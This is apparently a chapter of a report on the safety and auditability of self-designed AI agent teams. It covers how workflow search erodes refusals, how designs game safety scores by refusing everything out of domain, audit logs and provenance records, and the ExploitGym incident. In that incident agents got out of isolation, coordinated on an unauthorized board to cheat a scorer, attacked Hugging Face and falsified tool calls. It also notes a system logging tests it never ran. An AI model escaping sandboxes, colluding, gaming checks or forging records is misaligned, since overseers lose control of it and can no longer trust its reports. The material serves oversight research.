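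Shao and colleagues tried to fix the workflow by instructing the ensemble step to pay attention to safety. Harmful completions fell from 83.1 to 77.5 percent, and refusals rose to 13.1 percent, still far below the original 36.3 percent. Either such an instruction is a weak remedy or the ensemble step wasn't the only cause, since AFlow can also rewrite other steps' prompts. Choosing one of the three answers at random, with everything else unchanged, would help show which explanation is right.

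### How far the result generalizes

The difference is too large to put down to chance in how the team answered individual requests. But it comes from one selected workflow, so it doesn't show how often AFlow's searches end this way. The model is also two years old and produced harmful code for more than half of the requests even before the search. A model that refuses nearly all such requests would give an ensemble step fewer harmful answers to choose from.

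However, an agent that refuses most requests at the start may not keep doing so. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-Coder-480B at first refused 99.4 percent of the same kind of requests, but only 54.4 percent after it received strategies distilled from its own earlier coding work. That experiment changed the agent's memory but not the team's structure, so it supports the general worry about self-modification more than the specific worry about ensembles.

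Two other papers include a search for performance alone and measure safety afterwards, though neither repeats the experiment. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, ran such a search for 20 rounds and found a modest rise in safety, which they describe as insignificant. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, tested whether code written by an evolving agent could withstand known attacks. After a search for working code alone, security rose by 3.3 and 3.6 percentage points on the tasks used in the search but fell by 3.4 and 7.1 points on unfamiliar tasks. Each set had only 28 to 30 tasks, so each change amounts to one or two tasks.

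A search that ignores safety therefore doesn't always reduce it. The misevolution experiment is better evidence that a large drop in safety can go unnoticed, which is enough reason to test for one.

### Adding safety to the search

The obvious remedy is to score each candidate design for safety as well as performance. AgentBreeder does this, starting with seven designs that people wrote, such as a debate between models. It tests each design on a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark of harmful requests. It then groups designs with similar code and keeps the Pareto front of each group, meaning the designs that no other design in the group beats on one score without scoring lower on the other. A designer model produces ten new designs per round, each by altering one of these or combining two.

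The best of the seven hand-made designs gave safe answers to 40.8 percent of the harmful requests. Rosser and Foerster ran three separate searches, one for each capability benchmark, and the designs they selected gave safe answers to 86.0, 84.4 and 49.2 percent. They report an average improvement of 79.4 percent over the best hand-made design, but this averages two gains of more than 100 percent with one of about 21 percent. Their claim that capability stayed the same or improved is doubtful for the first search, because the selected design scored 62.0 on reading comprehension, lower than six of the seven hand-made designs.

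A search can also produce designs that exploit the safety score. One design scored 95.2 percent on safety but only 49.6 on a test of helpfulness, compared with about 86 for the hand-made designs. Rosser and Foerster found that such designs could score well on safety through a trivial trick, such as declining every question outside their domain. They excluded these designs from their selection and recommend measuring helpfulness to detect them.

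#### Combining two scores

If the search simply adds the scores, a large gain in performance can pay for a loss of safety. Harmony Harness instead runs several searches side by side with different priorities. Each one compares a harness *H* with the best value z_j so far on every objective *j*, and judges the harness by its largest weighted shortfall:

g(H) = max over j of λ_j × |z_j − f_j(H)|

Here f_j(H) is the score of *H* on objective *j*, λ_j is the weight, and a lower g is better. Suppose the best values so far are 0.9 for working code and 0.9 for security, with a weight of 0.5 each. Design A scores 0.90 for working code and 0.60 for security, and design B scores 0.70 and 0.75. A's largest weighted shortfall is 0.15 and B's is 0.10, so the search keeps B, even though A has the higher total score (1.50 against 1.45).

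Yu and colleagues compared rules for accepting new designs while keeping the rest of their method the same. With the largest-shortfall rule, the agent wrote code that both worked and resisted attack in 76.7 percent of 30 tasks, compared with 70.0 percent for a weighted sum and 60.0 percent for a rule that only required a minimum level of safety. The lead over the weighted sum is only two tasks, so I wouldn't give it much weight. The minimum-safety rule's lower score is easier to explain, because that rule doesn't reward making a design any safer once it clears the threshold.

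The methods' results on unfamiliar tasks matter more to an overseer than their results on the tasks used in the search. On one benchmark, Harmony Harness raised security by 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20.0 points on a different kind of task. On the second benchmark, the gains were 21.4 and 10.7 points. Harmony Harness kept about half of its improvement on unfamiliar tasks, while the other methods kept a third at most. The Darwin Gödel Machine's method, with both goals combined into one score, gained 20 points on the first benchmark's search tasks and none on the unfamiliar ones. A safety score from the search is therefore likely to be too high, and people should test the finished design on tasks that the search never used.

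#### Searching against an attacker

MaMa borrows AFlow's rule for selecting designs and adds an opponent. A designer model proposes a team by specifying its agents, their tools and who can talk to whom. An attacking model then rewrites the instructions of one agent, tries 25 attacks and reports the five that did the most damage. The designer uses this report to improve the team. The search maximizes the average of

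quality in a normal run + η × safety in a run under attack

where η, the weight of safety, is 1. The final teams were much safer under attack than the ones the search started with:

| Setting | Starting team, no attack | Starting team, one agent compromised | MaMa's team, one agent compromised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
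| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

Many of the improvements were structural. In the new teams, one agent often had to order an action, another to draft it and a third to approve it. This is the reverse of misevolution, since the search found structures that limit the damage a malicious agent can do. Most teams also withstood an attacker who controlled up to three agents, but safety dropped steeply beyond that.

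The extra protection sometimes lowers quality. When Nöther and colleagues had the search prepare for three compromised agents instead of one, the quality of the personal assistant fell from 3.4 to 1.5 out of 5. The method also does not always beat simpler defences. Malicious instructions hidden in the output of tools succeeded in 9.7 percent of cases against MaMa's coding team, compared with 7.9 percent against a starting team whose agents had been told to treat marked text as data only.

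AgentBreeder, Harmony Harness and MaMa define safety differently. AgentBreeder looks at how a team answers harmful requests, Harmony Harness at how secure its code is, and MaMa at what it does when one member turns hostile. A good score on one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a company could use MaMa to build a login-repair team that resists a hostile repairer, but the team might still write malicious software when a user asks for it.

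### Would a hand-made team have the same faults?

A person could easily have written the workflow from the misevolution experiment. Generating several answers and choosing among them is a standard technique, and Zhang and colleagues took their ensemble step from earlier work by people. The same workflow would presumably have refused just as rarely if an engineer had designed it.

AgentBreeder's seven hand-made designs also differ a lot in safety. A design in which the model first considers the general principle behind a question gave safe answers to 40.8 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 36.4 percent for a debate and 18.0 percent for a design that assigns expert roles. The last figure is doubtful, because when Rosser and Foerster counted harmful answers on the same benchmark, that design scored 46.4 percent, while 18.0 percent safe answers would imply about 82 percent. The other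 six designs range from 22.8 to 40.8 percent, so having people write the design doesn't by itself make a team safe.

Using a designer model changes the number of designs and the reason for choosing them. An engineer who adds an ensemble step can consider how it will handle a refusal, whereas AFlow keeps whichever design scores best. People who tune a team by hand for a benchmark may also come to overlook behavior that the benchmark doesn't measure, though more slowly.

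### Testing once and freezing the design

AFlow produces one workflow for a whole family of tasks, so its users can test that workflow before they deploy it. The 160 requests that Shao and colleagues used would have been enough to reveal the fall in refusals. If users then freeze the design, the result remains useful until the model, prompts or tools change, at which point they should repeat the test.

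A team that a model designs for each request has no such history. Testing every new script with 160 requests would often take more work than the job itself. The company could instead test a sample of the designer model's scripts, but a small sample can easily miss a rare dangerous structure, just as 20 reruns can miss a rare fault.

Components that pass tests separately can still be dangerous in combination. In the misevolution experiment, Shao and colleagues traced the danger to the combination of two ordinary steps, generating an answer and comparing answers. Harmony Harness uses tested components but assembles them anew for each task, and it produced seven different arrangements on 28 tasks. If a designer model may use only a few complete arrangements, such as the five in MANTA, engineers can realistically test them in advance, although different prompts could still make the same arrangement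 behave differently.

Engineers can also put some safeguards outside the team, with one program checking each request before any agent starts and another checking the finished work before it leaves the sandbox. An ensemble step can't override these checks. They will make mistakes, but engineers can test them once and keep them in place whatever team the designer model writes next.

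## Recording who was on the team and what it did

Suppose file 31 goes live without a login check, even though the team's design had passed its tests. To find out what the team did in that run, the engineers need records of the run itself, because the earlier tests covered other runs and a rerun may turn out differently. Someone has to decide what to record before the run starts.

### Five conditions for an audit

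*Auditable Agents* starts from the verdict that an auditor has to reach and writes it as five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the evidence from alteration. Each item depends on one condition.

The auditor must be able to recover the actions that matter, such as edits, approvals and requests to other agents. *Auditable Agents* measures this with two fractions: coverage, the share of these actions that appear in the log, and detail, the average share of the necessary fields logged for each action. Suppose the login team makes 12 edits and 24 approvals, and an auditor needs the agent, file, content and time of each. A log that lists all 36 actions but gives only the file and time scores 1 for coverage and 0.5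 for detail. The auditor can see that something happened to file 31 at 10:14, but not what changed or which agent changed it.

The log also has to cover the whole run, including retries, handovers and failed attempts. For example, a policy check might block an agent's email, and a person might then approve the agent's rewritten version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around the check. Gaps are also hard to interpret, because a missing step may never have happened or may not have been recorded. Markers at the beginning and end of each phase would help, but *Auditable Agents* treats interpreting gaps as an unsolved measurement problem.

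A policy can be checked only if the log contains the facts that its rules refer to. The paper considers only rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It excludes rules that take judgment to apply, such as a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer.

To attribute responsibility, an auditor has to trace an action from the agent that took it back to the person whose request started the work. For a repair in the generated team, this means tracing from the repairing agent to the script that started that agent, the designer model that wrote the script, and the engineer who typed the request. If the log records only the repairing agent, the auditor is missing the other three steps.

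Finally, the evidence needs protection, since a log that anyone could have rewritten proves little about the other four items.

*Auditable Agents* compares earlier tools and proposals against these conditions and finds none that meets them all. Coverage of the whole run and protection of the evidence are missing most often. The paper doesn't set minimum scores for particular uses, and nobody has yet used the scheme for a complete audit of a deployed system.

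### One missing field can make a rule undecidable

Take the rule that no agent may approve its own repair, and apply it to the eight self-organizing agents. Suppose that this time they repair the route files one by one and get two turns each, so an agent could repair a file in its first turn and review it in its second. For every repair *e* that the team accepts, the rule requires:

editor(e) ≠ approver(e)

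The auditor needs to know which agent made the repair, which agent approved it, and whether the approval was for that version of the file. This log contains all of that:

| Entry | Agent | Role the agent chose | Action | Version of file 23 |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 112 | 3 | Login Check Specialist | Edited | 7c1e |
| 187 | 3 | Access Control Reviewer | Approved | 7c1e |

The team broke the rule, because agent 3 approved its own repair. Now suppose the log identifies agents only by their roles but has more detail otherwise:

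| Entry | Time | Role the agent chose | Action | Version of file 23 | Tokens used |
|---:|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 112 | 10:04:12 | Login Check Specialist | Edited | 7c1e | 2,310 |
| 187 | 10:31:50 | Access Control Reviewer | Approved | 7c1e | 1,874 |

The auditor can no longer tell whether the team complied, because two agents may have chosen these roles or one agent may have chosen both. A hurried reader might see the different role names and conclude that the repair had an independent reviewer. This mistake would be easy to make with a real self-organizing team, since Dochkina's agents kept inventing new role names.

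*Auditable Agents* proves the general point that a rule is undecidable if any field it requires is absent from every log entry that could have supplied it. To decide the rule, the relevant entries must together contain all the required fields. The paper calls this "not a deep result", but it matters in practice because engineers choose a log's fields before they know what will go wrong, and more entries in the same format can't supply a field they left out.

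Recording the field only some of the time isn't enough either. If the log includes the approver for only 11 of 12 repairs, the auditor can't confirm that the twelfth followed the rule. But one proven violation shows that the team broke the rule, even if other entries are incomplete.

Even if the log of the generated 76-agent team gives only the agents' roles, an auditor who has the team's script can infer from its separate `agent()` calls that the repairers and checkers were different agents. But the auditor must be able to show that this script ran, and not a later version.

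The company also has to decide what "its own repair" covers. A repairing agent might create a checker, instruct it to approve the repair, and then accept that approval. The rule as written would permit this because the two agents would have different identities. An auditor could detect it only if the log recorded which agent created which.

### When there is no configuration to read

Much of this information exists before a fixed-structure team runs. The configuration for the three-role team lists the Scanner, the Fixer and the Reviewer, along with their instructions, tools and connections. The log only has to record which versions of the configuration and the models the team used, and an auditor can look up the membership in that configuration a year later.

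A generated team has no such list, even if the engineers freeze its script. The script shows what kinds of agents could have existed, but not which agents actually did.

The system therefore has to record each agent when it is created, whenever its instructions, tools, permissions or connections change, and when it leaves. These entries form the team's composition record. In a self-organizing team, the same eight members may stay throughout while their roles change every turn, so most entries would record changes.

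### AOrchestra's description of an agent

A good starting point for such a record comes from a system that creates agents as it works. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, describe every agent by four parts:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

The instruction I specifies what the agent should achieve and what counts as success. The context C is the background information the orchestrator selects for the agent. T is the agent's set of tools, and M is the model that runs it.

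AOrchestra's orchestrator has only two actions. `Delegate(Φ)` creates an agent from the four parts and gives it a subtask, and `Finish(y)` ends the run with the answer *y*. The orchestrator can't open files or run commands, so agents created through `Delegate` carry out every subtask. A new agent starts with only I and C, can use only the tools in T, and returns a summary of its result, any files it produced and any error messages.

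This arrangement is convenient for an auditor, although Ruan and colleagues designed it to improve performance and control costs. Every agent joins the team through the same function, with its description written out in full, so a few lines of code around that function could save every description.

The four parts don't cover everything an auditor needs. T may contain an editing tool without specifying which files the agent can edit. Φ also has no field for the agent's creator. AOrchestra doesn't need one because the orchestrator creates every agent, but a system needs one if its agents can create other agents.

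The orchestrator can also change. In one experiment, Ruan and colleagues had another model rewrite the orchestrator's instructions over several rounds so that it would choose cheaper models where it could. The same orchestrator model could therefore design teams differently in two runs. To identify the orchestrator, the composition record needs to include the orchestrator's instructions as well as its model.

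### The composition record, field by field

The record below extends AOrchestra's description to the login repairs. It uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text or file. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so an auditor can compare hashes to check that a saved script is the one that ran. Agents 1 to 40 are the readers, 41 to 52 are the repairers and 53 to 76 are the checkers.

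| Field | Entry for the login repairs |
|---|---|
| **Once for each run** | |
| Request | The engineer's name and exact words, the time, and a hash of the 40 original files |
| Designer model | Its exact version, settings and instructions |
| Design | The complete script and its hash |
| **Once for each agent** | |
| Identity and parent | Agent 47, which the repair stage of the script started |
| Instructions | The full prompt, including the report from the reader |
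| Model | The version that answered, as well as the name that the script requested |
| Tools | Reading and editing |
| Permissions | May edit file 23 only |
| Connections | Receives the report of agent 23 and sends its repair to agents 65 and 66 |
| **Whenever they occur** | |
| Changes | Any new instruction, tool, permission or connection, and who made the change |
| Abstentions | Each turn that an agent declined |
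| Approvals | Who approved what, and which version of it |
| Exit | The time, and whether the agent finished, failed or was stopped |

The record must include the instructions exactly as the agent received them, including the reader's report, because a misleading report could have caused a bad repair. Permissions should come from the system that enforces them, since a script can describe an agent as read-only without making it so. Permissions can also change during a run, so the auditor needs the ones in force when the agent made the edit.

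Recording abstentions and exits helps an auditor tell why an agent's turn has no other entry. Without those records, the agent may have declined, crashed or acted without leaving a trace. Recorded exits would also reveal the flaw in the sample script, which drops the results of failed readers. An auditor who finds 40 creations but only 39 successful exits knows that one file may have gone unread, even though the team's final report doesn't mention it. Numbering agents consecutively also exposes gaps, because a jump from agent 46 to agent 48 means an entry is missing.

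The runtime that starts the agents should write the record. If each script did its own logging, the designer model could leave a field out of one script and include it in the next. An agent's description of its own tools and permissions can also be wrong.

For a run with 76 agents, the record needs entries for 76 creations, 76 exits and 24 approvals or rejections, plus a few for the run as a whole. That is fewer than 200 entries, unless the agents change a great deal during the run. The company can keep a record this short for every run, even if it deletes most of the agents' messages after a month.

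### What current standards capture

Many companies use OpenTelemetry, an open standard, to record what their software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. The creation span must identify the model's provider and, where available, also includes the requested model and the agent's identifier, name, description and version. It includes the agent's instructions only if engineers turn on that option.

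The creation span has no dedicated fields for the agent's creator, tools, permissions or approvals. Nested spans may show which operation led to the new agent, depending on how the engineers set up the recording. The conventions also describe the creation span as mainly suitable for remote agent services, so a program that starts 40 readers on the company's own computer may record each invocation without recording a creation.

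The invocation span is more useful in one respect, because it can contain both the model the program requested and the one that generated the response, for example `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`, along with the temperature and the seed. This helps with undated model names like the ones in Liu's experiment, if the model provider reports the exact version.

These conventions are still in "Development" status, and OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository, so the fields may change. A company can add its own fields in the meantime, but monitoring products may not be able to use them. The monitoring company Honeycomb, for instance, requires a conversation identifier, an agent name and a type of operation, and asks for a different name for each agent in a team. Forty readers all called "Reader" would not meet this requirement, and roles that the agents choose for themselves would be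 unreliable as names.

Zhang proposes a format designed for teams that grow and shrink. Its events include creating and removing agents, messages, tool calls and human interventions, and links between events show which one led to which. An auditor can then work out who was on the team at any time *t*:

members at t = agents created by t − agents removed by t

The format comes with an example and a small program that checks a trace's basic structure. The program can confirm that the entries fit together, but not that they are true or that none is missing.

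Provenance models record where things came from. The best-known is PROV, from the web standards body W3C. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains how it fits agent teams. PROV links things, activities and the agents responsible for them. In the login example, agent 47 carried out an edit that used the reader's report and generated the new version of file 23. A relation called `actedOnBehalfOf` connects each agent to whoever delegated the work to it, so an auditor can follow these links from agent 47 back to the engineer.

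*PROV-AGENT* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends PROV to include agents' prompts, responses and decisions, and links them to the rest of a scientific workflow and its results. The aim is to trace how one agent's error spreads when other agents use its output. Its open-source software records these details in near real time, and the researchers tried it across small local devices, cloud services and supercomputers.

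Companies may not use a suitable format even when one exists. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28 percent of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible human in all their computing environments. They call the remaining problem the attribution gap. An action in this gap can look legitimate because the agent had a valid login and passed every formal check, but nobody can connect the action to a task that a person authorized.

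### Protecting the log

*Auditable Agents* describes four levels of log protection. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, the system allows new entries but no deletion or reordering. At level 2, a hash connects each entry to the one before it. At level 3, a digital signature lets outsiders check the log without trusting the system that produced it.

The chain of hashes works like this:

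h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

H is the function that calculates the hash. If someone changes entry 112 to name agent 5 instead of agent 3, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored with entry 113. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should keep a recent hash somewhere else or sign the entries with a key that neither the agents nor the people under investigation can use.

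These methods reveal changes made after an entry was written, but they don't ensure that the entry was true. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a log of tests that it never ran, and signing that log would not have made it accurate. Signing an old log doesn't help much, because someone may have changed it before it was signed.

Checking and recording tool calls needn't slow a team down much. *Auditable Agents* reports measurements for Aegis, a tool that two of its researchers helped build. Before an agent's tool call goes ahead, Aegis checks it against the company's rules and then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. It also records the tool, inputs, output and decision in a signed entry. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. By comparison, a language model typically takes between one and 30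 seconds to respond. At the median delay, 4,000 consecutive tool calls would add about half a minute to a run.

False alarms could take up more time. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls, and at that rate a run with 4,000 harmless calls would have about 48 interruptions. A company that only wants a protected log could record the calls without blocking any. The figures come from the tool's developers, and nobody independent has confirmed them. They also don't cover storing or searching the log.

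Aegis records the agent that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of delegation behind the call. A signed log from a tool like this could prove that agent 47 edited file 23, but an auditor would still need the composition record to find out who created agent 47 and why.

### Recovering authorship when the log is gone

Sometimes only the team's final text survives, for example when somebody pastes it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents implicit execution tracing, a method for recovering which agent wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key. While an agent writes, the method makes some words slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding words. Readers shouldn't notice the pattern, but an auditor who has all the keys can test for it.

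For each agent *a*, the auditor calculates how well a stretch of *w* tokens starting at position *t* fits that agent's pattern:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × Σ x_j(a), summed over positions j = t to t + w − 1

Here x_j(a) is the score of the token at position *j* under agent *a*'s key. The auditor moves this window through the text and divides the text wherever the best-fitting agent changes.

Nian and colleagues tested the method on teams of four to six agents, arranged in chains, stars and trees. It assigned between 81.8 and 86.7 percent of the tokens to the right agent. Two language models working from unmarked text never got above 33 percent, but they had no hidden pattern to use. Two older watermarking methods, which also hide a pattern in the text, are a fairer comparison, and they reached between 74.4 and 84.2 percent with a separate key for each agent. For teams of four, the new method led the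 better of them by only about three percentage points. Hiding the pattern did not significantly affect the accuracy of answers in tests on arithmetic and school mathematics.

The results were weaker for identifying the agent responsible for a failure. With the agents' names removed from the transcript, a model that used the recovered authorship picked the right agent in 21.5 to 24.5 percent of cases, depending on how it searched. With the names intact, it was right in 33.1 to 54.2 percent of cases. With neither the names nor the hidden patterns, the figure was at most 4.2 percent.

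The method works only if the company sets it up before the run and every agent cooperates. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the pattern, and Nian and colleagues did not test the method against people who try to remove or forge the pattern. The method recovers the order of authors in the final text, but not who communicated with whom. In the login example, a reader's report might cause a bad repair even if none of its text appears in the code. A login check may be only a line or two long, which is probably too short for a reliable statistical test. Permissions and approvals leave no such pattern, so the method can't show whether an agent approved its own repair.

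### Volume, privacy and reasons

A complete trace gets large quickly. Surapani and colleagues point out that a few dozen tool calls, several agents and a search through thousands of documents already produce a provenance graph that is slow to query. They suggest recording risky actions in full and summarizing the rest. But a summary may omit a field that a rule needs, and it is harder to predict which agents in a generated team will take risky actions. A company should therefore list the rules it wants to check and the fields those rules require. It can safely record the text of messages less thoroughly than the composition record, which is small.

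Detailed logs also threaten privacy. They may contain customers' data, the contents of private files and login credentials, which makes them attractive to attackers. Zhang's format stores a reference in the trace and keeps the text elsewhere under separate access rules, so an auditor can see that agent 23 sent a report to agent 47 without reading it. If the company later deletes the report to comply with data protection rules, a hash can still show whether a copy from another source is genuine, but it can't be used to recover the text. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges the conflict between keeping detailed evidence and keeping as little personal data as possible, but offers no tested solution. The legal duties to keep such logs make the conflict harder to avoid.

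A record covers only the channels that somebody connected to it, and agents may find others. Even a complete record shows what the agents did more reliably than why. Suppose agent 31 reports that it didn't flag file 31 because the file already had a login check. The log shows that the agent gave this reason. But the reason is more text from the same language model and may not describe what led to the decision. The agent may have overlooked half the file and then written a plausible explanation. The same caution applies to reasoning that a model writes before it acts.

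Recording dependencies gets a little closer to the causes. Surapani and colleagues describe a system called PCAS that saves, as each step runs, which earlier steps it depended on. An auditor could use this to establish that agent 47 had the reader's report when it edited file 23. The record wouldn't show whether the report made a difference, because the agent might have made the same edit without it. To find out, someone would have to repeat the step with a different report.

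Approvals by people have a similar weakness. A digital signature can prove that someone used the engineer's key to approve the repairs, but Surapani and colleagues explain that it can't prove the engineer understood and intended what the agents then did, even with stronger cryptography. If the engineer approved a script whose filter silently dropped unread files, the record will contain a valid approval of a design the engineer may never have understood.

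## When the real organization differs from the designed one

The composition record for the login repairs lists the connections that the script set up, but it can't include connections that nobody planned and no program monitors. Suppose repairing agent 47 saves a note in the project's temporary folder about an existing login function, and repairing agent 50 finds the note and copies the approach. Agent 47 has then changed what agent 50 did, even though the script contains no link between them.

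A team therefore has three structures. The designed structure is the agents and connections in the plan. The recorded structure is what the logs contain. The realized structure is the pattern of communication and influence during the run, whether or not anyone planned or logged it. Agents 47 and 50 are connected only in the realized structure, unless the company logs which agents read from and write to the temporary folder.

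Any place where one agent can write and another can read, such as a folder, a test log, a store of downloaded software or a message board, is a possible connection. The 76 agents form 2,850 pairs, and the script connects 36 of them (each of the 12 repairers has one reader and two checkers). A single folder that all the agents can use makes connections between the other 2,814 pairs possible. In the three-role team, the Scanner and the Reviewer are the only pair without a planned connection, so far fewer unplanned connections are possible. That is mainly because the team is small, and a designer model could write an equally small one.

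### Isolated agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and sandbox. The design included no connections between agents. Within days, about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

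The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day METR's account came out.

OpenAI gave the agents access to an internal package service so they could install software, and they all used the same copy. According to METR, the service was not built to hide one user's activity from another. Some agents noticed traces of others. On the evening of July 8, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help as a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

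An overseer who knew only the design would have predicted 1,200 separate workers. But the board allowed any two of them to connect, which made 719,400 pairs possible. METR counted 24,778 messages from one agent to another, enough to cover at most 3.4 percent of those pairs. METR believes this count is too low, and every agent could also read what the others had posted.

### Roles and rules on the board

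About ten hours after the first message, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. This successor became the main coordinator of the agents' attempts to cheat on the benchmark. While it was active, it sent roughly 10 percent of all assignments on the board. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but might help the other agents.

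The agents also developed rules about who owned a shared file and who could veto a change. In one case, only agent B was supposed to write to a store, but its file disappeared and B did not answer. Agent D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. B later thanked D for taking over. The rules didn't always work well. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan, then went ahead. After some confusion over identities, 19 agents published keys for signing their messages, but at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

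The organization changed quickly. The successor played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had its own coordinators. METR identified 11 important coordinators, and all of them had stopped running by early July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. An accurate organization chart from July 10 would have been badly out of date two days later. Still, the agents mostly kept their names while they ran, unlike the agents in Dochkina's experiments, which picked new roles for each task.

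### Why agents joined the attack

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires. Agents assigned these programs looked for another way to pass. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI had set up no such check. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

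For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR had a language model tag the reasons that appeared in their written reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
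| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to check these tags carefully, and an agent's stated reason may not be what led to its decision. If the tags are roughly right, most agents joined without an order, so a chart of who gave instructions to whom would explain why only a minority of the agents took part. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused or limited what they did. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did, so an overseer can't count on a team's members to report that its organization has changed.

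### Reconstructing the organization

OpenAI had extensive records, but they didn't directly show how the agents were organized. METR received the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent. It connected the transcripts by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

METR also used this method to test whether its data were complete. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of six more. The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so METR seems to have counted one message twice. METR concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, although because of gaps, the transcripts captured only a little over 90 percent of it.

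The earlier data were much worse. OpenAI had first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. At that stage, METR couldn't tell how sophisticated the coordination was. It also thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some project, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent. A chart from the second visit might therefore have shown this agent, the main coordinator, as a stage of work.

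Even the fuller data left several things uncertain:

- **Other channels.** OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorized communication that went through the package service. Agents also exchanged files on outside services, and METR could only judge from the transcripts that this was a small share.
- **False entries.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out better forgeries that it missed.
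- **The order of events.** The transcripts had no times for single actions, so METR estimated them. In a test, the median error was 12 seconds, but that test mostly covered stretches with many known times. Elsewhere the estimates could be hours off, which matters when one agent may have copied another.
- **The analysts.** GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the same model ran about 5 percent of the attacking agents. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

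Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to this choice of analyst and to OpenAI's right to redact the report. METR states in the report that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The criticism of the analyst is harder to answer. METR says it needed AI to cover the material in the time it had, but that it might not have noticed if the model had lied.

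### How far one evaluation generalizes

Many of the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The task was hacking, a large share of the targets were impossible, and some agents could run for days. About 95 percent of the attackers used an internal research model that METR calls highly persistent and that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI says this model's agents had trained during a period when earlier message boards existed, so they may have learned the habit of using them then. Even so, most agents apparently never used the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 participants made up 6 percent.

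But the first of those boards came from more ordinary work. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on May 12 needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day. A repairer that can't open a configuration file faces much the same problem. The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a public product, though it ran here without its usual safeguards.

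Other companies have had trouble too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents have escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. These incidents are evidence that agents get around limits, which is a weaker claim than saying hundreds of them will organize.

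It seems reasonable, then, to expect that capable agents will sometimes use a shared place to communicate when they get stuck, regardless of the plan. Predicting that they will form an organization of hundreds, with coordinators and recruiters, is a much stronger claim, and the July incident isn't enough to support it for a company's three-role team or its 76 generated agents. The incident also can't show whether generated teams depart from their designs more often than fixed ones, because it involved only one design, which people wrote.

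### Comparing declared and observed connections

An overseer can look for such departures by comparing three sets of connections. In each, (a, b) means that information can pass, or has passed, from agent a to agent b:

D = the connections that the design declares

P = all (a, b) where a can write to something that b can read

O = all (a, b) where b read something that a wrote

The overseer can work out P − D, the possible connections that the design doesn't mention, before the run. This requires a list of every shared resource and who can write to it, taken from the system that enforces the permissions. D was empty for OpenAI's agents, but P would have included every pair of agents that used the package service if the list had counted the service as a place to write. The overseer could then have asked for a separate copy of the service for each agent, or for a read-only one. A fixed or frozen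 design needs a new list only when permissions change, but each newly generated script needs its own.

After the run, O − D contains the undeclared connections that agents used, and D − O the declared ones that they didn't. Suppose the company logs every read and write during the login repairs and finds these differences:

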